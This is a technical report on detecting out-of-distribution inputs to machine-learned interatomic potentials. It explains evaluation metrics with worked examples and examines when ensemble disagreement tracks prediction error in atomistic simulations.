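# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with ensembles, nearest neighbours and Gaussian mixtures

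## What it means for an input to be out of distribution

A trained neural network returns an output for any input in the right format, even one that looks nothing like its training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging such inputs before anyone relies on the output. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, but the problem arises wherever a network receives inputs that its training data did not cover. Three types of detector are widely used. One measures how much the outputs of several networks differ, another measures the distance to the nearest training examples, and a third fits a probability density (a mixture of Gaussians) to the training data. Most direct comparisons of the three come from chemistry and materials science, where networks predict the energy of a set of atoms and the force on each one.

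### The training distribution

The training distribution, p(x), is the probability distribution that produced the training examples. An in-distribution input is a new draw from p, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a draw from some other distribution q. Machine learning commonly assumes that test inputs are independent draws from p, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. People use OOD detection because they expect this assumption to fail. In practice, they have only a finite sample from p and don't know q in advance.

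Whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, not on how odd it looks. Suppose the training data are snapshots of a crystal at 1,000 K and the test data are snapshots of the same crystal at 2,000 K. Atoms in the hotter crystal move further from their resting positions on average, but some of its snapshots look like those from the cooler one. Those snapshots are OOD by definition but probably harmless. A snapshot from the 1,000 K run with unusually large displacements is rare but in-distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection because an outlier may lie in a low-density region of the training distribution without any distribution shift. Where p and q overlap, no detector that looks at one input at a time can be perfect.

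Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift for classifiers. A covariate shift changes the input but leaves the label valid, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats receives a cartoon cat. A semantic shift introduces a new class, as when a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" receives a picture of an airplane, so neither label is correct. For a network that predicts energies, however, a correct answer always exists, because every arrangement of atoms has an energy. The network's prediction may even be close to correct for inputs far from its training data.

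What counts as a shift for atoms is partly a matter of convention. In *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025) list three kinds: a change in the elements present or the size of the system, a change in the size of the forces, and a change in which atoms have which neighbours. They label a structure OOD if it lies more than one standard deviation from the training mean in force size, system size or connectivity. Under that rule, four large published models made force errors 2 to 10 times larger on OOD structures. The rule is broad, because if a quantity follows a bell curve, about a third of the training data itself lies more than one standard deviation from the mean. For one of the four models, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan had to test on the training set because its developers had held out no data, so some of the "OOD"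 structures were training examples. A cleaner design uses a held-out regime, which is a whole set of conditions, such as a temperature range or a crystal phase, that researchers keep out of training and use only to test detection.

### The running example: networks that predict forces on atoms

An interatomic potential is a function that takes in the positions and chemical elements of a set of atoms and returns their total energy. Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials*, define the machine-learned kind this way, and add that it generally supplies the forces too. The force on atom i is the negative slope of the energy with respect to that atom's position,

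F_i = −∂E/∂r_i,

so one energy function yields a force on every atom. Here the function is a neural network, and its developers train it to reproduce energies and forces from a more expensive calculation.

That calculation is usually density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that works out the energy from the distribution of the electrons. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) reports that DFT's computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of a system multiplies the time by about eight. The OMol25 dataset holds more than 140 million DFT calculations and took billions of processor core-hours, or something like ten core-hours or more for each labelled structure. Jacobs and colleagues put DFT at about 40% of the United Kingdom's academic supercomputing in a recent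 year. Because labels take so much computation, training sets have gaps, and users want a faster warning than a DFT check on every prediction.

Potentials are mainly used for molecular dynamics, a simulation that computes the force on each atom, moves all the atoms forward by a tiny time step according to Newton's laws, and repeats. Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, simulated 699 atoms of silica glass for one nanosecond in steps of a quarter of a femtosecond, which required four million force evaluations. Tai, Ogbebor and Freitas (2026), in *Stable Machine Learning Potentials for Liquid Metals via Dataset Engineering*, point out that simulations with DFT forces at every step are usually limited to a few hundred atoms and a few picoseconds. Computing the properties of a liquid requires tens of thousands of atoms and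 up to nanoseconds.

In a simulation of this kind, the forces that the network predicts determine how the atoms move, and therefore which structure the network receives next. A small error in a prediction may move the next structure a little further from the training data, where the network's prediction may be worse.

Yuan and Head-Gordon (2025), in *Teachers that teach the irrelevant*, describe how this leads to failure. Training sets consist mostly of low-energy structures, because those are the chemically interesting ones. Structures with atoms much too close together or too far apart have very high true energies and hardly appear. For such a structure, the network tends to predict an energy near the training average, which is far too low. These errors create "holes" in the learned energy surface, and simulations fall into them because atoms move towards lower energy. A system at temperature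 T visits a state with probability proportional to exp(−E/k_BT), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, so underestimating an energy by 5 k_BT makes the state about 150 times too likely. In their simulations of aspirin, some runs squeezed two hydrogen atoms together until they flew apart, and in others a hydrogen atom drifted away from its carbon with no restoring force. Bonds broke within tens of picoseconds at 500 K, a temperature at which the real molecule stays intact. More training data lowered the test error but did little to improve stability.

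How soon a simulation fails depends on how much it samples. Tai and colleagues trained a potential on DFT simulations of copper at up to 2,500 K. Simulations with this potential were stable near the melting point (1,358 K) but crashed partway through at higher temperatures that were still within the training range. The time to failure was roughly inversely proportional to the number of atoms, so a system ten times larger fails about ten times sooner. Tai and colleagues interpret this as a small fixed chance of failure at each atomic collision, which means a short test run can easily miss the problem.

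A potential can also fail without crashing the simulation. In *Contrastive Regularization of Machine Learning Potentials* (2026), a potential trained on 950 structures of ethanol was tested in the usual way, on 1,000 held-out DFT structures. Long sampling runs with the same potential then produced energies well below the DFT distribution. All 32 runs agreed with one another, which points to a systematic fault in the potential and rules out an unlucky run. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) proves that a potential without built-in physical constraints can have tiny errors in energy and force and still sample a distribution almost entirely different from the true one. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a low error on held-out data from the training distribution doesn't guarantee a low error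 on the structures a simulation will reach.

### Embeddings, scores and thresholds

Raw atomic coordinates are hard to compare because rotating a molecule changes its coordinates but not its chemistry, and because two structures may contain different numbers of atoms. Many detectors therefore use the network's embedding of the input instead. A network computes its output in layers, each turning one list of numbers into another, and the embedding is the list of activations that some late layer produces.

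In a typical potential, each atom has its own embedding, computed from the atoms around it. The network converts each embedding into an energy for that atom and adds up these energies to get the total. In *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Zhu, Batzner and colleagues (2022) use the vector just before the final conversion, which has 8 or 16 entries in their networks. Tan and colleagues use 128 entries. Ideally, atoms in similar surroundings have similar embeddings, and an atom in an unfamiliar environment has an embedding far from any in the training data. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it only rewards accurate energies.

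Every detector in the following chapters computes a score s(x) for the input and flags the input if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The score can be the spread of several networks' predictions, a distance between embeddings, or the negative logarithm of a fitted density. In this report, a higher score always means that the input looks less like the training data, though some authors use the opposite convention. A detector is called post-hoc if it can be added to a trained network without retraining the network.

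For a potential, the scores of individual atoms must also be combined into one score for the structure. Zhu and colleagues add up the scores of all 27 atoms in their test molecule. A sum suits molecules of the same size, but in a large structure the scores of thousands of ordinary atoms can hide that of a single unusual one, which the maximum over atoms would detect.

Zhu and colleagues describe how a simulation usually uses the score. The program checks the score at each step, continues if it is low, and runs a DFT calculation if it passes the threshold. The new DFT result then goes into the training set, and the network is due for retraining. This procedure is called active learning.

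Detectors in the three main families use only in-distribution data. The alternative is to collect some OOD examples and train a second network to recognise them. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the standard objection that such a network will probably do well on the kinds of OOD data in its training set and fail on other kinds. The user cannot list in advance everything that might turn up.

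### Rare, uncertain and wrong

Users often want one score to measure three properties. An input is rare if the training distribution assigns it low probability, which depends only on the data. The model is uncertain about an input if several answers remain plausible after training. The prediction is wrong if it is far from the reference value, and checking this in the running example requires a DFT calculation.

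Uncertainty has two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or imperfect training, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the labels themselves, so more data of the same kind will not remove it. Tan and colleagues hold that DFT labels have no aleatoric uncertainty, whereas Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, count numerical error in the DFT calculation as aleatoric. The disagreement makes little difference here, since both groups regard epistemic uncertainty as the part that matters for potentials.

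Researchers usually reason that when an input is rare, no nearby training data constrains the networks' predictions, so the networks are uncertain and therefore probably wrong. They rely on this reasoning so much that OOD detection has become a standard test of uncertainty methods. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, notes that the task is most often used as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty.

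*On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) trained 30 networks on liquid silicon only and measured uncertainty as the spread of their predictions. On liquid silicon, the errors stayed reasonably within the spread. The paper then tested the networks on three crystal phases, varying the volume of each crystal. The spread ranged widely as the volume changed, while the error stayed large and almost constant. A threshold set somewhere in the middle of that range would have passed some of these OOD inputs and stopped others, even though the predictions were about equally bad for all of them.

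Li and colleagues argue more generally that rarity should not be equated with epistemic uncertainty. As in-distribution data accumulate without limit, the plausible settings of a network's parameters narrow to one and epistemic uncertainty goes to zero, but OOD inputs still exist. This argument concerns an ideal limit, and rarity and epistemic uncertainty may well still be correlated in the small datasets common in chemistry. Conversely, image classifiers are uncertain about photographs that contain several objects, and so have more than one defensible label, even though these photographs come from the dataset the classifiers were trained on.

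An input's rarity may also be a poor guide to the model's error on it. *Cluster-based machine learning potentials to describe disordered metal-organic frameworks* (2025) reports that, for individual atoms in familiar material, likelihood under a Gaussian mixture predicts the force error rather poorly. A network may interpolate well across a region with few training examples, or fit a region with many examples badly.

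The best score depends on the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares OOD detection with selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer where it is least certain, and finds that different measures of uncertainty work best for each. Similarly, in *probly*, a single network was clearly worse than an ensemble at detecting OOD images but not clearly worse at selective prediction.

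### How researchers measure a detector

Six invented inputs, four familiar and two novel, show how each measure works. Force errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström.

| Input | Source | Detector score | Force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | familiar | 1 | 10 |
| B | familiar | 2 | 90 |
| C | familiar | 3 | 20 |
| D | novel | 4 | 30 |
| E | familiar | 6 | 40 |
| F | novel | 7 | 80 |

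The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags against the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags by mistake, as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half. The two OOD inputs, D and F, and the four in-distribution inputs, A, B, C and E, make eight pairs. D scores higher than A, B and C but lower than E, and F scores higher than all four, so the OOD input scores higher in 7 of the 8 pairs and the AUROC is 0.875. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it allows a fair comparison between a distance and a log-density, which have different units, but it doesn't help in choosing a threshold.

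The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR@95) is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold τ is low enough to flag 95% of the OOD inputs. The table has only two novel inputs, so reaching 95% means flagging both, which requires τ to be below 4. E then becomes a false alarm, and the rate is 1 in 4, or 25%. FPR@95 can also mean the reverse. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. In the table, that means accepting everything up to 6, including D, so the rate is 1 in 2, or 50%. Anyone comparing FPR@95 figures across papers has to check which convention each one follows.

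Where the concern is error, researchers often use the Spearman correlation, the agreement between the ranking by detector score and the ranking by prediction error. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Without ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an input's two ranks and n is the number of inputs. From A to F the error ranks are 1, 6, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The squared differences add up to 20, which gives ρ = 1 − 120/210, or about 0.43. Input B does nearly all the damage, with the second-lowest score and the largest error. Mehdi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.229 between ensemble spread and error on 3.76 million molecules. Tan and colleagues add a caution about the measure itself: because it compares only ranks, a detector that reports far too little uncertainty everywhere can still get a high value.

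Precision and recall for high-error inputs measure more directly what matters to a user. Zhu and colleagues fix two cutoffs, one on the score and one on the true error. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that have a high error, and recall is the share of high-error inputs that the detector flags. If errors above 50 count as high, B and F are the high-error inputs. A detector that flags scores above 3.5 flags D, E and F. Only F has a high error, so precision is one third and recall is one half. Catching B as well would require a threshold below 2, which would make three of the five resulting DFT calculations unnecessary.

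Calibration concerns the size of the score as well as its order. If a method attaches a standard deviation to each prediction and the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of the errors should fall within one standard deviation. Tan and colleagues repeat this check for every multiple of the standard deviation. They report the miscalibration area, which is the area between the observed and ideal curves and is 0 for a perfectly calibrated method. A distance or a negative log-likelihood is not a standard deviation, so for one of their other measures they convert the raw score U into a variance aU + b, fitting a and b on validation data with known errors. If a method outputs a probability, as the reliability classifier of Mehdi and colleagues does, calibration means that about 90% of the predictions given a 90% chance of being reliable are reliable.

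The AUROC is ambiguous because it can be calculated for any two groups of inputs, not just novel and familiar ones, and this matters for almost every comparison between detectors. Many authors split the inputs into high-error and low-error groups and report the result under the same name. In the table, the high-error inputs are B and F. B scores higher than only one of the four low-error inputs, A, while F scores higher than all four. The high-error input therefore has the higher score in 5 of the 8 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.625 for "high error or not". The same scores give 0.875 for "novel or not".

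*P-DRUM* (Huang, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2025) uses "AUC" both for how well a score detects unfamiliar structures and for how well it detects large prediction errors. For the alloy Ni₃Al, its Gaussian-mixture score separates familiar structures from held-out ones with an AUC of 1.00. On familiar Ni₃Al structures alone, the same type of score separates high from low force errors with an AUC of 0.98, but high from low energy errors with an AUC of only 0.71. The mixture assigns each structure a single score, so it cannot rank structures differently for force and energy errors.

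Huang and colleagues set the cutoff for "high error" at the 20th percentile of errors, as do Tan and colleagues. Four in five inputs therefore count as high error, although most of them are ordinary, and the AUROC mainly reflects how well the score picks out the best predictions. Tan and colleagues report that moving the cutoff changed their values little, but a reader concerned about the worst 1% of predictions would still want to see the AUROC with the cutoff at the 99th percentile.

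## Disagreement among an ensemble of networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task. Training data usually don't fully determine a network's behaviour, so two networks that fit the data equally well can still give different answers on other inputs. The spread of those answers, called ensemble disagreement, can therefore be used as a score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the standard version in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles* (2017). They trained several networks from different random starting weights, averaged the outputs, and found that the average was less certain on images unlike the training data.

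### Computing the score

For an interatomic potential, the procedure starts with M networks trained on the same DFT data. Each network predicts the force on every atom of a new structure. If F_i^(m) is the force that network m predicts on atom i, the ensemble's prediction is the mean

F̄_i = (1/M) Σ_m F_i^(m),

and the score for the atom is σ_i, the square root of the variance

σ_i² = (1/(M − 1)) Σ_m |F_i^(m) − F̄_i|².

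Both sums run over all M networks. The largest σ_i among the atoms can serve as the score for the whole structure. The same formulas work for energies, with a single number in place of the force vector.

Papers compute the spread in different ways. Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, compute it separately for the x, y and z components of each force. They also divide by M instead of M − 1, which lowers the result by about 6% for eight networks. *Benchmarking Chemically Scalable Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Large-Scale Simulations of Multicomponent Alloys* (2026) replaces the standard deviation with the largest deviation of any of its eight networks from the mean, which is more sensitive to a single outlying network.

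*Predicting the Thermal Behavior of Semiconductor Defects with Equivariant Neural Networks* (2025) shows a typical use of ensemble disagreement, in a study of missing and misplaced atoms in gallium arsenide. Three networks predicted the forces on atoms during a five-picosecond simulation at 500 K. Structures for which the predictions had a spread above 0.01 eV/Å were added to the training set, and after two rounds of retraining the potential was ready for longer simulations.

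There is no agreed ensemble size. Kahle and Zipoli found that the spread had converged with eight networks. In *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*, the silicon study described earlier, Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues needed 30 networks for convergence, and the converged spread was 2 to 2.5 times the spread of four networks. The variance formula above has the same average for any M, so small-sample effects explain only a little of that growth. Because of this growth, a threshold chosen with four networks may not suit an ensemble of 30.

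### What makes the networks differ

Networks with the same architecture and data would be identical if nothing in their training were random. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares four sources of variation on the same carbon data.

Random initialisation gives each network its own starting weights. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

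Bootstrapping trains each network on a different sample of the dataset, drawn at random with replacement and equal in size to the original. Each sample repeats some structures and omits about 37% of them. The method assumes that the structures are independent, but successive snapshots of one simulation are nearly duplicates. A sample that omits one snapshot therefore often includes a close copy of it, and the networks end up too similar.

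Dropout switches off each node of a network at random with a fixed probability (10% in the carbon study). Its original purpose was to prevent overfitting during training. If dropout stays on at prediction time, repeated passes through a single network give different answers, and their spread is the score.

A snapshot ensemble also needs only one training run. Kurniawan and colleagues wait until the training error has levelled off, then save a copy of the network every 100 passes through the data. The copies differ because each training step uses a random batch of structures.

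In a shallow ensemble, all members share the layers up to the embedding, and each has its own final layer, or output head, that converts the embedding into an energy. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* applies this idea to MACE, a widely used type of potential, by attaching several output modules to one network.

The table gives approximate costs for M members, as multiples of the cost of a single network.

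| Source of variation | Training runs | Computing energies | Computing forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | M | M | M |
| Bootstrapping | M | M | M |
| Dropout | 1 | M | M |
| Snapshots | 1 | M | M |
| Output heads on a shared network | 1 | about 1 | M |

Forces still take a lot of computation in a shallow ensemble because each head predicts its own energy, and the slope of each energy needs a separate calculation through the shared layers. Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* that including the force spread of 32 heads in training multiplied the training time by about 3, 7 or 17, depending on the architecture. They reduced this training time by up to 96% by first training with an objective that takes less computation and adding the force spread only in a final round of fine-tuning.

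On familiar carbon structures, Kurniawan and colleagues found that the four methods they tested performed similarly. Random initialisation and snapshots gave almost identical results, although random initialisation required 100 training runs and snapshots required only one. The bootstrap spread correlated most strongly with the error but was often too small, particularly for forces. The dropout spread matched or exceeded the average error.

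### Why disagreement can signal novelty

A linear model shows exactly where disagreement comes from. Let the prediction be f(x) = w·x, the sum of the input's entries multiplied by their weights, and let training minimise the squared error ½ Σ_j (w·x_j − y_j)² over training inputs x_j with labels y_j. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces w with

w − η Σ_j (w·x_j − y_j) x_j,

where η is a small step size. Each correction is a weighted sum of the training inputs. It therefore lies in their span, which is the set of all points that weighted sums of the training inputs can reach.

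Now split the weights into a part w_∥ inside the span and a part w_⊥ at right angles to it. Training changes w_∥ and never touches w_⊥. Within the span the squared error has a single minimum, so w_∥ ends at the same value w* in every model, whatever the starting point. Model m therefore predicts

f_m(x) = w*·x + w_⊥^(m)·x_⊥,

where x_⊥ is the part of the input outside the span and w_⊥^(m) still has its random starting value. If the starting weights are independent, with mean zero and variance s², the variance of the predictions is

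Var f(x) = s² |x_⊥|².

Disagreement is zero inside the span and grows in proportion to the distance from it.

Suppose inputs have two entries, and all the training inputs lie on the first axis between −1 and 1, with labels equal to the first entry. Model A starts with weights (0.3, 0.8) and model B with (−0.5, −0.4). Training brings the first weight to 1 in both models and leaves the second unchanged, so they finish at (1, 0.8) and (1, −0.4). At the point (0, 2), which is off the axis, they predict 1.6 and −0.8. This large disagreement correctly marks the input as novel.

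The point (3, 0) is also far from the training data, but both models predict 3, because two linear models that agree between −1 and 1 on that axis must agree everywhere on it. Both predictions are correct if the true value continues to equal the first entry, but if it levels off at 1, both are wrong by 2 and the disagreement is still zero. The distance to the nearest training input, which is 2, would reveal the problem.

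Neural networks are not linear in their inputs, so their predictions can also diverge along directions the training data covers. But the final layer of a typical potential is linear in the embedding, so the result holds exactly for output heads trained with squared error on a frozen network, with the embedding in place of x. However, an embedding might have only 128 entries, and the embeddings of the many thousands of atoms in the training set will usually span the whole space. No embedding then lies outside the span, and all the heads become identical if training runs to convergence.

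A shallow ensemble therefore needs a source of variation other than random starting weights. Schäfer and colleagues build it into the training objective, the negative log-likelihood

½ [Δ²/σ² + ln(2πσ²)],

where Δ is the error of the mean prediction and σ is the spread of the heads. For a given error, the expression is smallest when σ equals the size of Δ. Training thus pushes the heads apart on structures with large errors and together on structures with small ones. Nothing in the objective concerns inputs outside the training set, so whether the spread grows there is a matter for experiment.

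### New elements and new arrangements

Vinchurkar, Abdelmaqsoud and Kitchin (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks with Shallow Ensembles*, tested ensembles with 64 heads on SchNet, an established network for atomic systems. They trained one ensemble on small organic molecules that contained only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and fluorine. The variance of the predicted energies was 0.09 for carbon tetrafluoride, whose elements were both in the training data. Replacing the fluorine with chlorine raised it to 62. Another ensemble, fine-tuned on gold, had a mean spread of 0.00022 eV per atom on gold and 0.613 on silver.

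The ensemble's disagreement also depended on molecule size. The training molecules had at most nine carbon atoms. For simple hydrocarbon chains, the variance stayed between 0.07 and 0.09 up to eight carbons, then rose to 0.16 at ten and 0.62 at twelve. From twelve to eighteen carbons it varied between 0.45 and 0.89 without a clear trend. The variance was therefore a good indicator of where the training data ended, but beyond twelve carbons it no longer showed how far a molecule was from that data.

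New arrangements of familiar elements were harder to detect. The gold ensemble had been fine-tuned on crystals, and its errors were larger on amorphous gold, in which the atoms have no regular order. Yet its average spread was slightly smaller there. Vinchurkar and colleagues suggest that small groups of atoms in amorphous gold resemble those in a crystal. That may explain the low spread, but it doesn't help a user, because the errors were still larger.

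In another test, Vinchurkar and colleagues froze every layer except the last and fine-tuned the heads on slabs of metal alloys. When they compressed and expanded the slabs, the energy error grew as the volume moved away from equilibrium, but the spread changed by only about 0.002 eV per atom. For slabs of non-metals, which were absent from the fine-tuning data, the spread was higher and grew away from equilibrium. This resembles the linear example, in which an input along an unfamiliar direction causes disagreement but an extreme input along a familiar one does not, though the experiment doesn't establish that the cause is the same.

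Schäfer and colleagues traced one failure of this kind to the shared layers. They studied an ionic liquid, a salt that is molten at moderate temperatures, using a dataset that included some very low-density structures. They trained a single network in the ordinary way and derived a spread from its last layer. For some of the low-density structures, the energy error exceeded 50 meV per atom while the estimated spread stayed low. The network's embeddings of these structures were almost the same as those of ordinary ones, so no choice of output heads could separate them.

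They measured the quality of the spread on a scale where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than assuming the same error everywhere. The original estimate scored −77.5%. Retraining only the heads lowered the score to −137.6%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 65.6%. Full ensembles are less prone to this problem because each network learns its own embedding, but the networks can still all make the same mistake.

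### Errors that every network shares

Suppose three networks predict 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02, and the true value is 1.50. All three make nearly the same error, so the standard deviation of their predictions is only 0.02, but their mean of 1.00 is off by 0.50, which is 25 times the standard deviation.

For any M predictions f_m with mean f̄ and true value y,

(1/M) Σ_m (f_m − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ_m (f_m − f̄)².

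The left side is the average squared error of the individual networks. On the right, the first term is the squared error of their mean output, and the second is their disagreement. In the example, 0.2503 = 0.2500 + 0.0003, so disagreement accounts for about 0.1% of the total.

In the same equation, the disagreement term cannot be negative, so the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of the members. Training several networks therefore gives better predictions as well as a detector score, and the improvement is greatest where the networks disagree most.

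The improvement has an awkward consequence for detection. Let b be the bias, meaning the error that remains after averaging over infinitely many random training runs, and let v be the variance between runs. The expected squared error of a single network is b² + v. For the mean of M independently trained networks it is

b² + v/M.

Averaging the networks' predictions removes the part of the error that disagreement measures and leaves the bias. If the average of 30 networks still has a large error, almost all of it may be bias. Disagreement can still predict that error if bias and disagreement tend to rise together on unfamiliar inputs, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

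The networks in an ensemble can share a bias because they have the same architecture, training data or objective. They also share any error in the DFT labels. *Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual uncertainty estimates cover only the error relative to the reference calculation, while the approximations in that calculation are often the main source of disagreement with experiment. To address this, the paper calibrates an ensemble against experimental measurements.

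Lu and colleagues found that the errors of any two of their silicon networks had an average correlation of 0.85 on 1,000 held-out structures of liquid silicon. If all the networks have errors of similar size, about 85% of the variance in error is shared and 15% is specific to each network. The typical shared error would then be about 2.4 times the typical spread, even on familiar material. Training ensembles on different subsets of the liquid data did not lower the correlation, which was 0.88.

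Kahle and Zipoli demonstrated this shared error in a small experiment. They trained eight networks to predict the energy of two atoms from the distance between them, using ten training distances. The networks were accurate between roughly 0.35 and 0.45 nanometres, where the data lay, but outside that range their predictions departed from the true curve together. The direction of the error depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each node applies to its input. At large distances, the predicted energies were too low for networks with the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and too high for networks with some other common functions.

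When Kahle and Zipoli assigned a random activation function to each node, the predictions at large distances spread out and the disagreement became a better guide to the error. At short distances, the networks still all tended to produce curves that were not steep enough. A Bayesian method that sampled many plausible settings of the weights worked better still, but it was feasible only because the network was tiny and had just ten training points.

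### Spread and error in larger systems

Kahle and Zipoli also tested ensembles of eight networks on three realistic systems, and each test included structures outside the training range. For an aluminium surface, the training data came from simulations at up to 1,000 K and the tests included structures at 1,500 K. For liquid water and for benzene, they trained on the structures with the lowest energies and tested on those with higher energies.

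Covering 90% of the force errors required multiplying the spread by 14 for aluminium, 7.7 for water and 1.4 for benzene. A user of the aluminium potential who stopped a simulation whenever the spread reached 10 meV/Å would therefore have to expect errors of around 100 meV/Å. The benzene ensemble used a different network architecture from the other two, so its better result may be due to the architecture, the molecule or both.

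Rescaling can correct a spread that is too small by a constant factor, but the factor must be estimated from labelled data similar to the new inputs. Rescaling also doesn't change the ranking of inputs. For aluminium, the structures with the largest spread had only slightly larger errors than randomly selected ones. For water, selecting by spread was clearly better than selecting at random. So active learning with an ensemble may save many DFT calculations for one material and almost none for another.

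The ratio of error to spread can also vary widely within a single element, as it did for the silicon networks of Lu and colleagues. They trained the networks on liquid silicon at 2,000 K because its atoms pass through many different arrangements. On eight crystal phases, the errors in energy were mostly larger than the spread and reached about five times its size. For a crystal with a missing atom and one with an extra atom, the predicted formation energies were wrong by around 1 eV, and both true values were more than one standard deviation from the prediction. As the atoms around the missing one relaxed, the spread changed by more than a factor of two while the error stayed near 1 eV.

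These results are less of a problem for OOD detection than for error estimation. The spread on liquid silicon reached at most about 2 meV per atom, and Lu and colleagues note that a threshold at that level would have triggered retraining in all the cases they discuss. They regard this as a defect because some of the flagged predictions were good. The spread was similar for two crystal phases, but the predicted energies were quite accurate for face-centred cubic and much less accurate for hexagonal close-packed. This ensemble would therefore be fairly good at showing whether a structure is unlike the training data, but not whether the prediction is usable.

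Ensemble disagreement does not always fail on defects. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) trained potentials for tungsten on deformed crystals, simulation snapshots and simple defects, then tested them on clusters of atoms cut from more complex defects. Ensemble disagreement performed satisfactorily on these clusters but struggled in a second, more complicated test.

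### When disagreement stops growing

A detector score should at least keep rising as inputs move away from the training data. Kurniawan and colleagues tested this on carbon, where they could control the distance by stretching and compressing perfect crystals. Their dataset contained 4,788 structures of diamond, graphite and one- and two-layer graphene, mostly from simulations between 300 and 900 K. They built 100-member ensembles with each of the four methods and compared the predicted energies of the deformed crystals with DFT. They varied the spacing by up to 10% either side of equilibrium, or 20% for graphene and graphite.

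Near equilibrium, the predictions for graphene and graphite were accurate, and the DFT energies fell within one standard deviation of the mean. The predictions for diamond were much worse. Most DFT energies lay outside that range, and the predicted energy flattened out instead of rising when the crystal was stretched. Diamond was in the training set, but a two-dimensional projection of the atomic environments showed that the perfect crystals used in the test hardly overlapped with the training data.

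As the crystals moved further from the training data, the spread at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error continued to grow. This happened in all three materials and with all four kinds of ensemble. An ensemble of SchNet networks trained on the same data was also overconfident, and its spread sometimes levelled off too. A low spread could therefore mean that a structure is close to the training data or very far from it.

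One proposed explanation is that the activation function saturates. The networks used tanh, whose output approaches −1 or 1 for large inputs and then barely changes. If an extreme structure drives all the nodes in the last hidden layer to these limits, further compression no longer changes the predicted energy. Each network's output becomes a constant, so the spread stops growing. The predicted forces are slopes of the energy, so they shrink towards zero in every network, and the disagreement about them shrinks too.

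Kurniawan and colleagues checked the node outputs for graphene in the bootstrap ensemble. At a lattice spacing of 2.0 Å, about a fifth below equilibrium, the outputs were saturated, clustering at −1 and 1, and the spread was low. At 2.3 Å the outputs were more varied and the spread was high. Both observations fit the explanation that saturation lowers the spread, but the outputs were also saturated near the equilibrium spacing, where the structures were familiar. Because saturation occurs both where the predictions are good and where they are bad, it cannot by itself account for the fall in spread.

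The test is inconclusive because it shows saturation without removing it. Training the same networks with an unbounded activation function would be more informative, but Kurniawan and colleagues leave that for future work. The SchNet result is some evidence that saturation isn't the full explanation, since SchNet's standard activation function has no upper limit. Kurniawan and colleagues also suggest that networks without any relevant data collapse to similar outputs, but this describes the result more than it explains it.

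Raising the dropout probability to add variation widened the spread of predictions for stretched diamond, and the spread then matched the error better. It made little difference for compressed diamond. At a dropout probability of 80%, the networks could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve and predicted nearly constant energies.

The early rise in the spread is still useful. A molecular dynamics simulation moves the atoms in tiny steps, so it will usually pass through the region where disagreement is rising before it reaches the region where disagreement falls. A program that stops the simulation at the first high score can therefore stop it before disagreement falls, if the threshold is low enough. This doesn't protect a search for new crystal structures, which may propose a structure that is already far from the training data.

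### When no setting of the weights fits the data

More training data reduces both disagreement and error, but it cannot remove the error caused by misspecification, which is the inability of a model family to fit the truth even with unlimited data. Suppose the true function is y = x² and the model is a straight line, trained on a very large number of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line with the smallest squared error is y = x − 1/6, and every training run will converge to it. At x = 0, every run's prediction is off by about 0.17. At x = 2, they all predict 1.83 while the true value is 4, yet the disagreement is zero at both points.

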